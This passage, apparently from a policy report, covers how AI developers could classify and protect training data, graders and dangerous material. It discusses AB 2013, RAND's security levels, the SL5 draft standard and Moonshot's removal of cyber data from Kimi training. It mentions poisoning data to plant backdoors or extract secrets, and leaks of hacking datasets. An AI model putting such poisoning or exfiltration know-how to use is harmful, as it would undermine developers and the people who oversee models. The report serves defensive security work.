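Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, identifies timing as a stronger point in xAI's favour. The takings claim depends partly on whether a company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI first released Grok-1 in November 2023, ten months before California's governor signed AB 2013, so it could not have planned for the law.

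xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and the duty to publish remains in force.

### What the published summaries reveal

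According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California summary covers its systems together and divides their data into broad groups, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018. A rival can't learn from such broad categories which partner supplied what, how much data came from each group, or which model used it. xAI's summary also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, and the company says it reveals no trade secrets.

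Reflection voluntarily published far more about Beam, including much of its recipe. Popular AI discusses what an illustrator could learn about whether Grok was trained on one of their drawings. A training-data summary might give the illustrator a source and a range of dates to investigate, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts these summaries, xAI will struggle to show that complying would make it lose anything valuable. The law would also do little to help copyright owners, who need the details that the summaries leave out.

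### The case for disclosure and the case against it

Copyright owners cannot license their work or sue over its use if they do not know who used it. Users have an interest in disclosure too. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote California's training-data disclosure bill, wanted users to be able to compare competing systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI replies that consumers care how a model performs, not what it trained on, but a doctor choosing between two models might reasonably want to know whether either had trained on medical text.

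Researchers need training data to interpret test results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looks impressive, but the model may have trained on many similar ones.

Computer security offers a more general argument for openness. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes the field's long-standing principle that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows how it works. Hiding a design can slow an attacker, but relying on secrecy creates false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding flaws. The principle applies well to a developer's methods for removing private or illegal material, because outsiders could help improve those methods, but less well to hidden tests. These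 tests are more like a password than a design because they stop working once the model can read them.

The argument against disclosure is that finding out which data filters work costs money, while a rival can copy a published list of them for nothing. A developer that must publish such results has less reason to pay for them. Published details can also help attackers. The name of a data vendor gives a gang like Lapsus$ a target, and a list of crawled sites with collection dates could help someone plant false text in the next crawl.

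Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may also hide datasets to protect themselves from copyright claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. That is a fair criticism of secrecy about where the text came from, but xAI's selection and cleaning of that text could still be its own work.

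Developers' and rights holders' interests conflict more over text taken without permission than over licensed text. A publisher that sold an archive to xAI already knows it did, so publishing its name would mostly help xAI's competitors. An author whose book came from a pirate library may have no way to find out unless the developer discloses it. A law could therefore require precise sources where the developer had no permission and only broad categories where it did. The EU template partly follows this approach, since developers name the sites they crawled but give only general information about licences from rights holders.

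### Three compromises

**Summaries by category** expose very little to rivals, but readers have to trust them. A developer could describe a pirated collection as "publicly available data" without enough detail for anyone to object. California's SB 53, a separate law on the safety of advanced models, lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Applying the same rule to training data would protect recipes, but it would also let developers black out embarrassing sources unless someone checked their reasons.

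**Confidential filing** gives a regulator the details that the public summary omits. The EU already has a version of this, in which its AI Office can ask for technical documentation on where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it. Copyright owners still can't see the file, so they depend on the regulator to notice their works and act.

A regulator that collects such files also becomes a valuable target. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of losing their own list of sources, so that an average of 0.1 lists leak a year. If all five give copies to a regulator with the same 2% chance of a breach, the average doubles to 0.2, and one breach could expose all five lists. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading the files on the developers' premises and keeping only its conclusions.

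**Supervised access** lets independent auditors examine the data and publish what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers show the most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team, who would sign strict nondisclosure agreements. Executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Newspapers suing OpenAI already inspect its data in a similar way. An auditor who later joined a rival could take the developer's recipe there, so the paper recommends waiting periods between audit and industry jobs.

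Auditors also need to keep some things secret, such as private tests. To find out whether a model trained on a test, an auditor could search the developer's corpus for the questions, but a developer that logs the searches would then have the test. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to hide. They suggest cryptographic methods as one possible answer. For example, both sides could turn their texts into coded fingerprints and compare only those, though simple fingerprints would miss reworded questions.

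A developer might prefer to let auditors ask only whether the corpus contains a given passage. Bucknall and colleagues think this could help find copyright violations but would not be enough for a broad search for harmful content, because the auditor has to know what to look for. The answers can also reveal how much the developer took from each source. If an auditor asks about 1,000 random pages from a website and finds 400 in the corpus, the developer has used about 40% of the site, give or take three percentage points. Software could repeat this for 200 websites in an afternoon, with 200,000 questions, and expose much of the developer's selection. The developer would need to limit the number of questions, and the auditor would then have to choose which sources to leave unchecked.

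## What do existing security standards say about data?

A developer that must show it took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret could cite a published security standard. Detailed standards exist for model weights, but none of the main AI security standards sets a level of protection for a training corpus, a preference dataset or a grader. Some cover the know-how behind these assets, and others deal with tampering.

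### Five levels for model weights

Most later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill, time and money, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
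| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

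A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop most attacks of the matching class, but the wording is weaker for level 5, where someone could only "plausibly" claim that it would.

The attacker classes apply to data as well as weights, but many of the defences do not suit data. RAND focused on weights as "the critical leverage point". Only training and serving systems need to read weights, so from level 2 upwards the benchmark requires developers to keep them on servers and off laptops. A developer could store a finished corpus the same way, but not its instructions to annotators, which thousands of freelancers have to read on their own screens.

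### Five levels for know-how

In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacker classes and adds five new levels for insights. A developer first meets a suitable level for its weights, then adds the measures for insights. The two levels can differ, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The framework describes what it would take to stop a given attacker, and the developer decides which insights are worth that effort.

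The evidence is structured expert opinion. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten in writing, and the researchers interviewed eight experts in more depth. The experts judged which attackers could use each attack method and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Most of the experts worked in security, and the published breakdown lists one in AI research and none in training data.

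The researchers ended up with 44 ways to steal an insight. Thirty-eight came from the weights report and six were new:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tampered software packages and vendors with access to information. That fits the public cases, since Scale AI left instructions on open links and a tampered package led to the breach at Mercor. But the benchmark introduces fixed software versions only at level 3, although this precaution protected users of LiteLLM's container image. A vendor could therefore meet all the additions for levels 1 and 2 and still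 install the next tampered package.

#### Compartments

The main recommendation is that developers should divide their insights into compartments so that few people or machines hold all of them. At level 2, developers informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal sensitivity labels and lists of authorised people, with software to enforce both. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and at level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

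Compartments would suit a corpus fairly well. In the earlier example of 200 people who could all read a corpus, each account had a 0.05% yearly chance of takeover, so an intruder had just under a 10% chance of getting everything. Suppose instead that the corpus comes from eight groups of sources and each person can read only one, except for three who set the proportions. The chance of losing everything through a single account is then

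1 − 0.9995³ ≈ 0.15%.

The chance of losing part of the corpus is still about 10%. The three people with full access also become obvious targets for bribery or recruitment, and the experts were more worried about human intelligence operations than any other kind of threat.

These protections slow work, because removing duplicates requires comparing documents across groups and mixture experiments require training on all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect major trade-offs at levels 4 and 5, which could involve isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work. The experts mostly agreed that such measures were useful and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost.

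### Where know-how ends and data begins

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count "data strategies" as insights, and give new methods of cleaning or curating data at scale as an example. They exclude raw datasets, along with other inputs such as computing power. They include both an idea and its practical implementation. These definitions settle some cases and leave others open:

| Material | Is it an algorithmic insight? |
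|---|---|
| Filters, source proportions and ordering | Yes, as a data strategy |
| Raw web pages or user conversations | No |
| A cleaned and packed corpus | Probably not, though it is no longer raw |
| A new method of learning from preferences | Yes |
| The preference records | Probably not, since they are data |
| Instructions to annotators | Probably, if they contain know-how that improves the model |
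| A grader | Unclear; it is code that puts know-how into practice, but developers also buy and store it as data |

Leaving datasets out is a problem because a thief can often work out the know-how from the data. If a developer protects its recipe at level 3 but its labelled corpus at level 2, a level 3 attacker can get most of the recipe by stealing the corpus.

RAND points out that model weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, which is one reason to secure the weights before adding measures to protect insights. The same reasoning applies to a training corpus or a preference dataset, but RAND's framework has no matching requirement for either.

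The framework does cover training data as a way insights could leak. At level 2, developers should control whether they train models on their own secret techniques, since a model might repeat them to unauthorized people. This rule is sensible for internal research notes and would apply equally to hidden tests.

### RAND's six properties applied to data

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, who needs access, the medium it is stored in, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more affect how much a thief would want it: transferability (how easily it works with other models) and shelf life (how long it stays valuable). The entries below apply these properties to datasets, which RAND did not do.

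| Property | Pretraining corpus | Preference dataset | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens of terabytes; days to copy | About 10 gigabytes for a million records; just over a minute to copy | Often kilobytes; 10,000 rubrics copy in under a second |
| Access | Data engineers and cloud hosts | Vendors hold many records; each annotator sees a few | Task writers, vendors, and machines that score attempts |
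| Medium | Bulk storage | Databases, spreadsheets and written instructions | Code, test files and prompts for judging models |
| Observability | Partial, through memorised text and public summaries | Partial; answers show what the model learned to prefer | Very low; answers do not contain the hidden tests |
| Transferability | High | Low for comparisons, higher for the chosen answers | Fairly high if the tasks suit the thief's model |
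| Shelf life | Years for rare text, less for ordinary web pages | Often short, because models' mistakes change | Until models find the tasks easy |

A corpus resembles weights because it is large, and a developer can keep it on a few servers and watch for big transfers. A grader is more like an insight because it is small, copied to many places and useful to other developers. Theft of a grader is also harder to detect, which makes it more attractive.

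The parts of a preference dataset differ more in the protection they need, because the instructions leak easily while the comparisons soon lose value. A developer that assigned one security level to the whole collection would probably protect the instructions too weakly or the old comparisons too strictly.

The six properties leave out the owner's obligations to other people. That omission makes sense for a training technique, which doesn't involve patients or copyright owners, but it means a developer can't use the six properties alone to classify data. For example, a log of medical questions from three years ago would score low on transferability and shelf life, but the developer would still have to protect the people who asked them.

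### The draft standard for level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants AI developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Current best practice at frontier developers falls short of that level, according to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the group's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. The draft supplements the US government's general catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and secure chips.

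The draft lists the assets to protect, beginning with "covered models", which are the models a developer has decided need level 5. It adds research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable, which might include a grader. It also lists outputs, because a rival could learn from them, and inputs, because someone could use them to poison a model or plant a backdoor. The draft does not give theft of a dataset as a reason to protect it.

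#### Sensitivity levels

The draft also defines five sensitivity levels for jobs, SenL-1 to SenL-5. A developer assigns a level to every position according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. Staff at SenL-1 sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and repeat screening every 18 months. Staff at SenL-5 repeat screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

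The criteria in the draft do not mention datasets. A data engineer who could copy the whole corpus but never touched the weights might therefore get a fairly low level, unless the developer counted the storage system as critical infrastructure. The draft leaves the detailed definitions to a separate framework document. A Hacker News commenter, luiscosio, who reports having helped with that framework, describes it instead as a system for labelling assets, including training data and evaluation sets. The two accounts could both be right if an asset's label determines the level of the people who handle it. A forum comment is weak evidence, though, so the published draft is the better guide to what developers would have to do.

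#### Screening for poisoned data

The rules on incoming material explicitly mention datasets. The developer must hold all external data in a separate staging area while software checks it for poisoning and other attacks. People then review what the software flags. The developer also records which version of the detector checked each item, so that it can recheck items when detection improves. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

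A developer could add a sensitivity label at the same checkpoint, because someone is already recording where each file came from. The draft doesn't include this labeling step.

#### A speed limit designed for weights

One of the strongest measures in the draft would protect some data much better than other data. Systems that can read covered weights must sit in an enclave with a physical limit on how fast information can leave, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get the weights out quickly. The draft leaves the exact limit open. Suppose it is 1 gigabyte a day, and that the developer uses the same limit for data:

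| File | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | 164 years |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 5.5 years |
| A million preference records | 10 gigabytes | 10 days |
| 10,000 rubrics | 100 megabytes | 2.4 hours |
| Ten-page data recipe | 30 kilobytes | 2.6 seconds |

The limit would make it infeasible to steal the corpus or the weights, but it would barely delay the theft of a recipe. The developer has to protect small files, such as a recipe, by controlling who can open them.

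A level 5 developer's data would still benefit from the rest of the design, because the whole internal network would be cut off from the outside world. Its data vendors would be the weak point, because thousands of annotators in dozens of countries can't work from phone-free, shielded rooms. The draft requires suppliers to pass security rules on to their subcontractors, which would help with data vendors too, but most of its supply-chain guidance concerns chips and other hardware.

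### What developers have promised

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research paper on the risks of very capable AI, makes the broadest statement about data. It says that developers should in principle protect every stage "from data to pretraining to posttraining", and that an attacker's most likely immediate target is the finished weights. Its measures mainly protect weights, such as giving people access only while they need it and watching for unusual use.

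The paper also discusses confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps information encrypted except inside the processor. This could in principle protect data throughout training, but it would require large changes to infrastructure and make training code harder to debug. It also wouldn't help with material people have to read, such as instructions to annotators.

A research paper does not commit the company to anything. Developers make their public commitments in safety frameworks, which they revise often. The 2025 versions compare as follows:

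| Developer and framework | What the security commitment concerns | Separate level for data or graders? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Theft of weights | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | General controls for highly capable models, such as layered defences and limited access | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Theft of weights, with levels based on RAND's | No |
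| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hacking or theft of high-risk models | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Theft of "critical model information" by a motivated non-state attacker | No, though the phrase could include some data |

The companies may still protect their data without publicly promising to. xAI told a court that it restricts access to its datasets by role and by time, and all five companies have commercial reasons to guard their training methods. They had a good reason to start with weights, because these frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic misuse, and a stolen model can help someone build a weapon much sooner than a stolen corpus can. As a result, outsiders have no public commitment on data to hold the companies to.

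#### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar focus. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety and security chapter promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout each model's life. Meta refused to sign the Code. The detailed measures are mostly for protecting unreleased weights, and include encryption and background checks on people who could access them. As part of the measures against insiders, developers should also check training data for signs of tampering.

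The Code exempts a model from these security duties if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. A similar exemption would make sense for data, since guarding an ordinary web corpus achieves little when a better one is free. But it would have to exclude licensed and personal material, which an owner must protect even when better datasets are available.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. It has no equivalent rule for datasets. If a dataset were stolen, the developer would not have to report the theft as a safety incident under that law, though it might still have to tell its customers or licensors.

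### Government guidance on AI data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued *AI Data Security*, guidance specifically about AI data. The three main risks it covers are untrustworthy sources, deliberate poisoning and drift, rather than loss of confidentiality. Drift is when the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data.

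The agencies' main advice is to track where data came from, verify that nobody has changed it and digitally sign each approved version. These measures show whether someone has altered a grader, but not whether someone has copied it. Records of origin still help after a theft by showing the developer whom to warn.

The guidance includes ordinary protections against theft, such as encryption, access controls and secure deletion. It also advises organisations to classify their data by sensitivity and, in general, to give a model's output the same classification as its input. Matching the classifications works for a ministry that uses a model to summarise its own secret files. An AI developer that trains a public model on secret demonstrations can't follow this advice literally, because the model's answers to the public would have to be secret too.

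The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since issued two relevant drafts. One, dated 16 December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI under the headings Secure, Detect and Thwart, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The other explains how to find and label sensitive material scattered across emails, file stores and other places. *Comment Now Draft Guidelines Data Classification Practices*, from NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for that draft, invited comments until 30 March 2026 and calls such labelling an initial step towards secure AI model training. A developer could use the method to find stray copies of annotators' instructions, but would first have to decide how sensitive the instructions were.

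General classification schemes have the same limit. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Data Security Levels* run from 0 to 5+, and each level sets out how staff should store and share a file. An AI developer could apply these levels to a grader, but the scheme gives no guidance on whether a repaired grader should be a 2 or a 4. That depends on how long the repair took, how many rivals could use the grader and who else has a copy.

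Security specialists have started to ask for standards that include data. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. They ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance. One of the top ten priorities was a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, but none was specifically about theft of training data. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, which could affect their advice on testing and audits more than their ranking of data.

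*AI Integrity* (2026) comes closest to proposing what is missing. It recommends that NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary standards for frontier developers, with three levels matched to attackers' abilities. The standards would protect the confidentiality of training data and algorithmic innovations as well as weights. But a standard that put all training data in one category would still give a public web page the same protection as a private medical conversation.

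## How should each asset be classified and protected?

No published standard sets protection levels for training data, so developers have to choose their own. The scheme below is a proposal for a hypothetical frontier developer that sells access to its models, keeps their weights private and buys tasks from several vendors. The scores are judgements, and a developer in a different position should change them.

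### Scoring an asset

The developer first gives the asset a score from 0 to 3 on each of four questions:

| Score | Rival gain | Harm to third parties | Legal duty | Danger if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A free equivalent exists | None | None | None |
| 1 | Saves up to $1 million or a month | Minor | A general promise of confidentiality | Saves a skilled attacker some time |
| 2 | Saves up to $20 million or six months | Serious for a few people or companies | Specific duties, such as deletion dates | Lets a less skilled person carry out a limited attack |
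| 3 | Saves more than that, or nobody sells a substitute | Severe, or serious for many people | Duties whose breach could bring huge damages or the loss of a model | Real help with a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on critical systems |

Rival gain here means the gain to the best-placed rival that might plausibly get the asset, whether directly or from another thief.

The fifth measure is shelf life, the number of months before the rival gain falls by one point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a technique can lose its value because something better replaces it or because others discover it independently. The same is true of data, so the developer should estimate how long each would take and use the shorter time.

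The protection level is then

level = max(*G* − *n*, *H*, *L*, *D*),

where *G*, *H*, *L* and *D* are the scores for rival gain, harm, legal duty and danger, and *n* is the number of whole shelf lives that have passed since the developer obtained the asset. Level 0 is Open, and anyone may have the asset. Level 1 is Internal, for staff and contractors with a work reason to see it. Level 2 is Restricted, for people on named projects. Level 3 is Sealed, for a short list of named people, and the files stay on machines the developer controls.

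Suppose the developer owns rubrics for 10,000 contract-law tasks. Lawyers spent eight months writing and repairing them, so rival gain is 3. The rubrics contain no personal data and would not help anyone build a weapon, so harm and danger are both 0. The vendor's contract requires confidentiality, so legal duty is 1. If the rubrics have a shelf life of eight months, they start as Sealed, become Restricted after eight months, then drop to Internal after sixteen and stay there for as long as the contract lasts.

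Taking the highest score works better than averaging or adding the scores. A collection of conversations about mental health might score 1, 3, 3 and 0. The average, 1.75, would round to Restricted, even though a leak could ruin lives. Adding the scores would rank a file with four scores of 1 above a set of weapon instructions with a single 3.

### The high-water mark rule

Scores apply to one kind of material at a time, but developers store many kinds together. The US government addressed this problem in FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). An agency rates the damage it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). A computer system then takes the highest rating of anything stored on it, a rule called the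 high-water mark.

NIST gives the example of a purchasing system that holds sensitive contract information and routine office records. The contract information rates moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, and the office records rate low on all three. The whole system therefore rates moderate, moderate and low, and staff have to protect the office records as carefully as the contract information.

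The rule applies to each property separately, which suits training data. Raw web text needs little confidentiality, but a developer must still prevent anyone from planting harmful pages in its copy. Similarly, a published grader is no longer secret, but someone who altered it could teach the model to cheat. The developer should therefore score integrity separately from confidentiality, so that a file that needs protection from changes isn't automatically treated as secret.

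A later US standard, FIPS 200, merges the three ratings into one by taking the highest. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), which sets rules for US military and intelligence systems, keeps the three ratings separate instead. This lets agencies choose controls more precisely and leaves them with fewer to adjust afterwards.

#### Why everything drifts to the top

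Even with separate ratings, the high-water mark rule pushes large collections upwards. Suppose a corpus has 40 sources, and each has a 5% chance of containing something that deserves the top level. The chance that the whole corpus ends up there is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

Connections between systems have the same effect. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) asks whether an agency can still rate a system as low impact when the barriers between systems have become porous. An AI developer's systems are also closely connected, because a training run must read from nearly all of them.

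If everything is classified as Sealed, hundreds of people will need access to Sealed files for ordinary work. Managers will approve requests without reading them, and staff will copy extracts somewhere more convenient. The few files that need a short list of readers will then be no safer than the rest.

The developer can prevent much of this drift by separating material before setting a level, as in the earlier example of a corpus that is 2% licensed news. It also needs a way to lower the level of material derived from sensitive files. For example, a named reviewer should be able to mark a chart of average document length Internal even if the corpus is Sealed, because the chart reveals almost nothing about the documents. Without such a reviewer, every chart, sample and summary will inherit the top level.

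Sometimes the rule sets a level that is too low. A rival learns very little from one task's success rate but can see from 5,000 of them what the developer is working on. FIPS 199 allows for raising the level in such cases. In another of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds no information rated above low for confidentiality, but its managers raise the system's rating to moderate because disclosure of how it works could do harm.

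### The classification

US agencies have a catalogue that suggests a provisional level for each type of information. NIST is revising it in the *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024). The table below suggests provisional levels for the imagined developer's assets, assuming that they contain no weapons or hacking material and that the environments use invented records.

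| Asset | Rival gain | Harm | Legal duty | Danger | Shelf life | Level at first | Level after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 months | Internal | Internal |
| Data recipe, with test results | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 months | Sealed | Restricted |
| Licensed content | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 36 months | Restricted | Restricted |
| User conversations | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 months | Sealed | Sealed |
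| Preference data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | Restricted | Internal |
| Annotator instructions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 months | Restricted | Internal |
| Environments | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 months | Restricted | Restricted |
| Graders and held-out tests | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 months | Sealed | Restricted |
| Logs of model attempts | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | Sealed | Internal |

A held-out test should stay Sealed for as long as the developer uses it, whatever its age, because a leak would make all later results on it unreliable. An environment built from a real company's messages should get the same harm and legal-duty scores as user conversations.

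#### Logs of model attempts

A rival can train on the successful attempts recorded in logs, and logs can also expose a grader. A judging model might explain, for example, that a report lost marks for leaving out the termination date, and anyone who reads enough of these explanations can reconstruct the rubric. Under the high-water mark rule, a log that exposes a grader takes the grader's classification level. Engineers tend to think of logs as a by-product, however, and keep them in general monitoring systems that much of the company can read.

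The developer can classify most logs at a lower level if software removes the grader's comments and scores before saving each log and stores that feedback separately. Engineers investigating a tool crash rarely need the scores. After a year, the logs mostly describe the behavior of a model that the developer has replaced, so their classification drops two levels.

#### Preference data

A collection of a million preference comparisons may have cost millions of dollars, but its classification drops to Internal after six months because comparisons lose value as models change. Its danger score stays at 1 because it may include prompts that still produce harmful answers.

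A six-month shelf life may be too short if the most likely thief is a newcomer with a newly pretrained model. If specialists wrote some of the chosen answers, the developer should store those separately as expert demonstrations and give them a shelf life of a year or more.

#### Annotator instructions

The developer can make the Restricted level workable for its annotation manual, even though thousands of freelancers have to read it, by dividing the manual up. It could publish its broad priorities, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Each annotator would get only the rules for the current task, perhaps five pages out of fifty. The full manual, with the reasons for each rule and the rules that failed, would stay with the few people who edit it. If one freelancer's pages leaked, they would then reveal about a tenth of the manual, without the reasons for the rules.

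#### An argument against tables like this

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to match controls to types of insight. A training recipe can exist in code, in documents and in its developers' memories, and a thief can steal each form in a different way. If a table treats the recipe as one item, a company might encrypt the code but overlook slides that describe the same recipe.

The same is true of graders and annotator instructions. The developer should therefore apply the level to the information in every form, so that a slide quoting a Sealed rubric is Sealed too. It should also choose controls for each copy based on how that copy could leak, though no label can stop people from sharing what they remember.

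### Data that is dangerous in itself

Some training material could hurt people even if no rival could profit from it. Developers collect such material when they try to make models safer. For example, when a filter removes instructions for making a pathogen from a training corpus, the rejected pages may end up together in one folder. A thief could then copy them in a few seconds, whereas before they were scattered among billions of documents.

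Labels can concentrate dangerous text without moving it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that leaves such text in the training data but puts a special marker in front of it. To train the method on hacking material, the researchers sorted sentences into hands-on attack techniques and conceptual or defensive discussion. They used an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists in each group. The difference between the two averages,

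*u* = (*c*₁ − *c*₂) ÷ |*c*₁ − *c*₂|,

gives a direction that runs from conceptual text towards practical attacks. Sentences that lie far enough in that direction get the marker. In the hacking experiment, 849 of 20,294 documents came from the dangerous group. A thief with the marked corpus could find them with one search.

A useful specialist collection can be very small. *MiST* (2026) describes a cybersecurity training set of about 1.24 million documents and 976 million tokens, or roughly 3.9 gigabytes of text. Copying it at 1 gigabit per second would take 31 seconds.

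Tests of dangerous skills need the same care. *KaliBench* (2026) tests how well models use the hacking tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security specialists, and scores answers automatically. Automatic scores can also serve as rewards in training, so someone who stole a private test of this kind could use it to make a model better at hacking. The paper discusses possible misuse and describes precautions taken for the test's release.

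#### What Moonshot's filtering shows

The best public evidence that data choices affect a model's hacking skill comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the RL environments but kept general coding material. It did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

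According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot found that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as reinforcement learning increased, although nobody had set out to train that skill. Moonshot traced it to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement-learning mix.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version that had trained on the removed material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

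| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data cut the score by 9.5 points and doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The two versions differed mainly in their data, so this is good evidence that data choice shapes such skills. But the filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 points the unfiltered model had gained over its predecessor. General coding ability probably accounts for much of the rest.

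The released model is still good at hacking. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, it matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Publishing the weights also makes the removed data more dangerous, because a thief could train the public model on it and perhaps recover some of the missing 9.5 points. The benefit to the thief might be small, since DeepSeek's open model already scores higher than the filtered one. The danger would be much greater if a developer had removed the only good instructions for a biological weapon from the training data of an otherwise capable open model.

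#### Choosing a level for dangerous material

The danger score should measure what a file adds to what anyone can already find. An article about a flaw that everyone has fixed would score 0, while working attacks on unfixed flaws could score 3. The danger of an attack can fall quickly, because it loses most of its value once people install the fix, but weapon instructions can stay dangerous for decades.

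Material that scores 3 for danger should be Sealed and stored apart from other Sealed files, because people who work on those files, such as editors of contract-law rubrics, have no reason to open it. The developer should also consider whether it needs to keep the text. After filtering a corpus, it could delete the rejected pages and keep only coded fingerprints, which would let software recognise exact copies in the next crawl. But researchers need examples to train a better filter, so the developer might keep a few hundred pages. For tests of weapons knowledge, it can store the questions and answers separately, because the answers are usually more dangerous.

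### Controls for each level

The main finding of *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) is that ordinary security practices, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, already cover many risks to AI data. The exceptions mostly involve tampering. A developer can therefore build most of the protection below from standard security measures. Each control also applies at all levels higher than the one listed.

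| Control | Starts at | Leak route it narrows | Main cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Internal | A tampered package or stolen credential that opens everything | Rebuilding steps that compare documents across stores |
| Short retention | Internal | All of them | Old experiments become impossible to repeat |
| Access by project | Restricted | Departing staff and contractors | Waiting for approval, and seeing less of other teams' work |
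| Vendor audits | Restricted | Shared vendors | New vendors start later, and small ones may drop out |
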